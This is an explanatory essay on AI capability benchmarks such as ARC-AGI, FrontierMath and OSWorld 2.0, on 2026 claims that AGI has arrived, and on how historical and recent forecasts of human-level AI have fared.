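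### Abstraction and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in November 2019 to measure abstraction, the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle has three to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer. In 2025 the home page of ARC Prize still read "AGI remains unsolved. New ideas still needed."

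The early results supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Scores then rose quickly by two routes. The best open-source entry in the 2024 ARC Prize contest reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters by training on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. The second route was reasoning at run time, which OpenAI used in its model o3. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

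Neither system was just a larger GPT-4o. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 approaches and attributed the rise to extra computation at the time of answering, not to bigger pretraining runs. One of its examples, the Tiny Recursive Model, repeatedly revises its own answer and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. This shows that size wasn't the missing ingredient for ARC-AGI-1. It doesn't show that a small network could be generally intelligent, because the model works only on the kind of puzzle it trained on.

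| Test | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020); 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% (o3, April 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, by February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (best frontier model at launch) | 62.7% and 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles with several steps, each depending on the one before. Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of method did two to three times worse on it than on ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that all shared a fundamental weakness in combining rules. But part of the drop occurred because the designers had made the new puzzles resist the search methods that worked on the old ones. The best scores have also risen considerably since most of the systems in their review appeared.

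People are reported to score 100% on these tests. For ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two of the two to ten people who attempted each puzzle solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Vahdati and colleagues put the average individual's score at 60%. A model that scores 84.6% is therefore well ahead of a typical person, though still behind a panel of people.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games that have no instructions. Astra's two scores on it came from the same model in two harnesses.

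ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with it in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A full screen is 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 40 screens, while some games run to hundreds.

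OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning from earlier actions, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The score compares the number of actions Sol took with a human baseline, so it isn't the share of games that Sol finished. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

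ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses on games it keeps private. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with Sol's 7.8%. The harness with OpenAI's memory features raised Astra's score to 99.9% and cost less to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that much of the coverage, including its own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and so had credited the new model with the effect of the new harness as well.

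OpenAI's harness contained no rules or solutions. Astra still had to explore, guess at the rules and plan, and Sol did much worse with the same memory features. So the model did the learning, and the harness determined how much of what it learned it could use on the next move. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in that harness, against 35.2% in the standard one. That setting should leave little private reasoning to keep, so most of the gain probably came from a better record of the game.

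Researchers disagree about whether such help is fair. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep, and deciding what to write down is arguably part of intelligence. But OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would struggle too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not a harness designed for the benchmark, whose builders may have done part of the thinking. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

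The result supports the view that engineering will fill the gaps. Part of what looked like poor abstraction was poor memory within a task, and changing two settings largely fixed that memory problem.

Astra devised its own shorthand in its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. ARC Prize describes this shorthand as a compact symbolic model of the game. Marcus, who had argued for symbols, expected designers to supply such machinery, but Astra produced some of it while playing.

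### Learning to reason by trial and reward

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. His group tested them on problems about stacking blocks and disguised versions in which misleading words replaced the names of the actions. In September 2024 the group reported that the best ordinary language model solved about 63% of the plain problems and hardly any of the disguised ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved about 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the disguised ones. It solved only 24% of a set of longer problems that needed at least 20 steps.

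The main change was reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. OpenAI kept the details of o1 to itself, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer is already known.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward r_i, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
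4. Training makes every token in a solution more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a right solution scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right solution 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to show the model which steps to take. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Its solutions grew longer during training as it began to check and revise its work.

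This method can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Some argue that reasoning models are not fundamentally new because their abilities were already in the network and training made them reliable, much as Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" suggests. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the originals often caught up or overtook them. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers at Nvidia replied that longer training on more varied problems let a model solve some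 that the original never solved in any of its attempts.

There is also a good case that training on reasoning was a new ingredient. Before then, scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen by only five points in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. One correct answer in 256 attempts is of little use to a person who can't tell which one it is, so reliability is a large part of the ability to reason.

Reinforcement learning was decades old and the network was still a transformer, so developers combined known methods rather than discovering a new principle. But a list of ingredients with only text prediction and scale would have left out reinforcement learning, which mattered. Critics were right that larger pretraining runs would not be enough, though any who concluded that language models were the wrong place to add what was missing were mistaken.

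### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models still lacked a general ability to reason. They tested models on four puzzles that they could gradually make harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. A simulator checked every move in a model's answer.

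The group compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

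The best-known reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who listed an AI model as his co-author. He noted that long solutions ran into limits on answer length, and that models could write a short program to solve a 15-disk tower when he asked for one. He also pointed out that Apple's river-crossing puzzles have no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, yet the study marked the models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen later called his reply a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged mistakes in it, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

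Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain then repeated two of the puzzles. Given only river crossings that had solutions, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still went wrong at around eight disks, even when they could give their answer a few moves at a time, so the length limit didn't fully explain their failures.

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will finish a ten-disk tower without a mistake only 36% of the time. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant reduced such errors by giving a language model one move at a time and taking a vote among repeated answers. Their system completed a 20-disk tower, more than a million moves, without an error. This showed that people can build systems from these models that avoid the collapse Apple found. It didn't show that the system could plan such a task, because the researchers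 had supplied the strategy and divided up the work.

### Research mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would not solve the hardest problems for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4.

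Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections are far too small to explain the rise. Meanwhile, developers had extended reinforcement learning on checkable problems and given models more time and better tools. These methods suit mathematics unusually well.

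A correct final answer doesn't require a complete proof, and people had chosen the problems. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, would be stronger evidence if mathematicians confirm it. AGI Society points out that a different, unreleased model produced the proof and that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it.

### What has not clearly fallen

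Agents still fail to complete many ordinary computer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, an agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading messy receipts, matching them with email and bank records, noticing a new message that changes the task, and asking the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld test, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes.

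On the new test, an agent's full score is the share of tasks in which it meets every checkpoint, and its partial score is the average share of checkpoints it meets. For the three later systems, the figures below are those reported by the systems' developers and listed on a leaderboard kept by the company Steel.

| System | Full score | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab's own test |
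| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular helped to create the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Subset of tasks that run offline |

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, not the share of tasks it finished. Fable 5.1 had a higher partial score but completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, Fable 5.1 met about 62% of the checkpoints on average, so it was not close to finishing many of them.

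XLANG Lab found that agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. The group thinks progress depends less on larger models or longer budgets than on agents that keep track of the whole task. This is another prediction about the limits of scale that newer systems will test. Agents also have room to improve on other tests of professional work. Snorkel AI lists best pass rates of 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam and 15.8% on a test of building financial models in spreadsheets.

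Intuitive physics is harder to judge. The near-chance scores on Meta's IntPhys 2 videos date from 2025, before the current models. Newer evidence comes from a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in November 2026. All nine could steer the robot around a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 trials.

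Those failures may reflect clumsy controls as much as a poor grasp of physics. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra stood bottles upright in five of ten attempts, then in all ten with better control software and no change to the model. Systems trained for particular physical jobs can also do well. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

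AI has partly gained the ability to learn from little data. Large models can now learn a new game from little experience. On levels of ARC-AGI-3, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions than the median person who completed them. But it started with everything it had learned in pretraining. Researchers who study language learning estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as much. Nobody has shown that a system can acquire the general competence of large models from as little language as a child hears.

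Lasting learning after deployment has changed least. OpenAI's memory features helped Astra within a single game, and in the robot test each model had five practice runs and could save instructions for later. Neither method changed the model's parameters. The tests didn't measure whether a system gets steadily better at a job over months, as an employer would expect a person to. The clearest published figure is still GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage, given by Hendrycks and colleagues, and it is a year old.

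### The claims that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said an "AGI era" was starting and suggested that people might later regard Astra as the model with which AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said in an interview quoted by AGI Society. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI.

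OpenAI's charter uses economically valuable work as its standard. In October 2026 EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its predecessor by 6.2 points on a new internal version of that test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. A gain over an older model doesn't show that either model outperforms people at most jobs.

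Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He judged that Astra met only one or two of ten criteria, Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports. The criteria come from a bet he made in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately.
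- Do much the same with a new novel.
- Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize.
- Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize.
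- Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can verify.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its work on formal proofs suggest that it is close on at least two. But three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that did only the other seven would fail, as would almost every person. The list is a reasonable standard for Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI, but it is too strict for a definition based on an ordinary adult.

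AGI Society compared Astra with proposals going back to Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Its only evidence on that game, and on the Lovelace Test of whether a machine can originate something its designers can't explain, came from earlier GPT models. Another older proposal, Wozniak's coffee test, requires a body. AGI Society found evidence for Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had tested the model directly on others. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

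### What a pass is worth

A test result is evidence about an ability only to the extent that a system without the ability would have done worse. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model can form new abstractions, and that a model with this ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If a model without it would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance to 89%. If practice on similar problems would let a model without the ability pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 39%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before its breakthrough, and Vahdati and colleagues admit that they can't separate better reasoning from data leaks or tuning to the benchmark.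 Astra's result is more convincing because ARC Prize kept the games private, but developers could still practise on the public ones.

Researchers can also check whether a gain carries over to other tests, and Astra's did so unevenly. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse on some tests of long documents and customer support. An improvement in general intelligence should have raised most of those scores, unless Astra lost other skills in training or the index mainly measures knowledge.

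Failures can mislead in the same way. Sol scored 7.8% partly because it couldn't remember what it had just worked out, so the score understated its ability to learn a new game. Apple's study counted failures to solve impossible puzzles as failures of reasoning. Changing the memory, the tools or the format of the question takes far less work than developing a new architecture, so it is worth trying before concluding from a low score that a new idea is necessary.

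## How forecasts of human-level AI have turned out

Critics who name an ability that machines lack rarely say how long machines will lack it. Forecasters who give a date are easier to check if they also define what will happen by then, but many don't. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found many of them too vague to grade.

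AI forecasts with specific dates can be about a single task, such as winning at chess, about AGI as a whole, or about a method that someone expects to produce AGI. Their accuracy has differed a good deal among these three types, so an overall verdict on "AI forecasts" would be misleading.

### The first deadlines

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to American operations researchers, which he and Allen Newell published the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the passage. Simon pointed out that one computer already designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, another played a fair game of checkers, and a third composed music. He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

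- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

A chess player quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read the articles about the program behind the chess prediction, and he laughed because he "knew too much about chess". By 1967 the best chess program played about as well as an ordinary club player. The music and psychology predictions are harder to grade, because critics disagree about aesthetic value and psychologists adopted computer models for some but not most of their theories.

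These were forecasts of particular achievements. Simon (1998) told a correspondent that they had nothing to do with the Turing test. But in the talk where he made them, he also predicted, with no date more specific than "in a visible future", that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion | 1967–68 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
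| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967–68 | Usually dated to 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra |
| Simon, 1960, reprinted 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980, or 1985 counting from the reprint | Failed |
| I. J. Good, 1962: machines start to design better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978 | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation", so roughly the 1990s | Failed |
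| Minsky as quoted in *Life*, 1970: a machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–78 | Failed, but Minsky denied making the forecast |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced 1981: intelligent computers | About 1992 | New hardware and software, but not the promised intelligence |

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of these quotations to their original texts and thinks later writers have exaggerated some of them. He doubts that Simon's twenty-year forecast meant anything like AGI, because it comes from a passage about comparative advantage in which Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough terrain or face-to-face service. But under comparative advantage, people can keep jobs that machines could also do. Simon's forecast was about what machines would be technically capable of, and it was wrong.

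The *Life* quotation is more doubtful. The reporter, Brad Darrach, quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, described it doing things far beyond its abilities, and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Minsky's 1967 forecast is safer to cite because it appears in his own book.

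By the early 1970s the delays had become a political problem. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for a British research council and concluded in 1973 that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He largely blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

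Japan's project began in the next period of optimism. Its planners gave themselves ten years to build computers that could reason, converse and translate, using many processors carrying out logical deductions in parallel. The project produced such machines, along with an operating system and programming languages for them. But the applications fell far short, and ordinary computers had become fast enough to make the special hardware unattractive. In 1992 the Japanese government, which had spent about $400 million, offered the software free to anyone.

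### How typical the optimists were

Muehlhauser argues more broadly that early optimism was less uniform than people now remember. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was almost completely false because it was static. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to publish one.

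The earliest survey he found dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected intelligence at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take longer. These researchers were much more cautious than Minsky, but nearly three-fifths of them still expected success by 2022. By most definitions of AGI, those forecasts were too early, though the latest of them could be called right if the first large language models count as AGI.

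Muehlhauser also found little talk of human-level AI in the 1980s boom, which was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. A search for individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 found only three. He concedes that his study was not systematic. His findings correct the impression that the whole field made the same mistake, but the people who named dates still have a poor record.

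Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

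A set of 55 forecasts didn't support the joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The study's best-known conclusion was that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable forecasts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this conclusion rests on a spreadsheet mistake. The column that Armstrong and Sotala read as "expert or not" apparently recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and "expert authority" was one of the answers. Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was therefore counted as an expert, while Ben Goertzel was not. Ray Kurzweil and several others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

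AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, had sorted an edited version of the same data by occupation. Armstrong then counted the dates that fell 10 to 25 years ahead:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

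The groups differ, and people who work specifically on AGI have been the most optimistic. After the correction, forecasts still cluster at around twenty years for every group except the last, though the numbers are small. The sample is also lopsided, since Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

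### How survey dates have moved

Surveys avoid some of this bias because they also reach researchers who would never publish a forecast. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a stricter standard than AGI. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave it a 50% chance of arriving, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

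| Answers collected | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The wait researchers expected for human-level AI shrank by 27 years, when it would have shrunk by only eight if they had kept to their original date. The survey questions hardly changed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in wording don't explain the drop, at least up to 2023.

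The answers in the latest round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, predate most of the progress of the last two years. Only about 10% of the people invited responded, which left 1,580 usable answers. The organisers think the sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it was drawn from.

Survey dates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the date by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation was 2098. That is 56 years later than the date for every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In 2016, researchers who were asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those who were asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. The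 dates in the table are therefore better evidence of a change in opinion than of when AGI will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave later dates in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, expects it by 2047. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

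These dates are easy to misread. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, so the date when the chance reaches 50% must be later. The forecasters were also predicting what the panel will agree on. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the institute had to reword an earlier report because it had presented an answer of this kind as a plain probability.

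In 2025, volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus collectively gave "weakly general AI" an even chance of arriving by around 2027. By July 2026, after a year of rapid progress, that date had moved more than a year later, to August 2028. To meet the site's criteria, a single system must pass tests that include a Turing-style conversation, a reading test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The forecast therefore depends partly on when someone runs the tests, as well as on when a system could pass them. The even-chance date for a more demanding version, which includes robotics, was October 2032.

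Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts have also moved closer over a longer period, from about 50 years ahead to about five. They find a similar trend in surveys and in models based on computing power. They consider this agreement a meaningful signal, but warn that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods.

### Forecasts by people close to the laboratories

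Hassabis's forecast has shortened faster than those in the surveys. According to Tom's Guide, he told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or a little sooner, and in October he gave the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine a range of two to three years. The far end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months.

Sources differ about Hassabis's intermediate forecasts. The Free Press Journal (2026) notes that the magazine gave his earlier 2026 estimate as three to five years, while other outlets reported longer estimates from Davos in January and New Delhi in February. Hassabis also admitted that he had used urgent language partly to get governments and the public to pay attention. In 2011, Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he still gave that date in 2023. None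 of the forecast dates has arrived yet.

In a January 2025 post, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI and its rivals did release several agents that could browse the web or write software, and in a McKinsey survey that summer, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up at least one. There is much less evidence of the material change. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. Altman said only that these things might happen, so his forecast was not strictly wrong, but it was too optimistic as a guide to 2025.

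Amodei was more exact. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic says that AI wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and it uses these tools more than most companies do. Amodei's dates were too early, and by more if he meant the whole industry. But many programmers found the idea absurd when he made the forecast, and he was right that AI would write a growing share of code.

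His forecast for 2026 is looser. In an October 2024 essay, he wrote that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, could come as early as 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. By the autumn of 2026, only part of what he described had arrived. AI systems were producing research mathematics, but the best agents failed more than half of the office tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

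### AI 2027 as its authors grade it

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has systems far beyond human ability. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. The other writers had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Readers often took it for a flat prediction instead. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, defining AGI as the ability to do 90% of knowledge jobs.

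In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores and revenue, had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, events that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three years, which would move the automation of research from 2027 to 2028.

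The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 until January 2025 and had moved to the end of 2029 by that August. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rebuilt forecasting model released in December, predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the model behind the AI 2027 scenario had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then.

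The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier. The group's November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These forecasters deserve credit for revising in public, but a median that moves by two years within a year is only a rough guide for planning.

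### Single tasks, where caution was often the mistake

Forecasts of individual tasks have been more accurate, though some were too early and others too late. Six and a half years after the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Levermore (2023) graded its forecasts for 32 tasks. The surveyed researchers' answers implied that about nine of the tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were.

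He also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, only modestly better than the 50% forecaster. But stretching or shrinking all their timelines by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, and so did shuffling the dates among the tasks, so the researchers knew something about both the pace and the order of progress.

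The total was good because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI had advanced faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well as a person within five and a half years, but it still couldn't by 2023. They expected it to take 35 years to build a system that could win the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

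Go is the classic example of forecasts that were too cautious. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

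Forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts for MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The median forecast was that AI would solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022. It solved 50.3%, about what the forecasters had expected for 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI an average chance of 2.3% of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in AI gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One unexpected result can't refute a 2.3% forecast, but a forecaster who had said 50% would have given that result about 22 times the probability.

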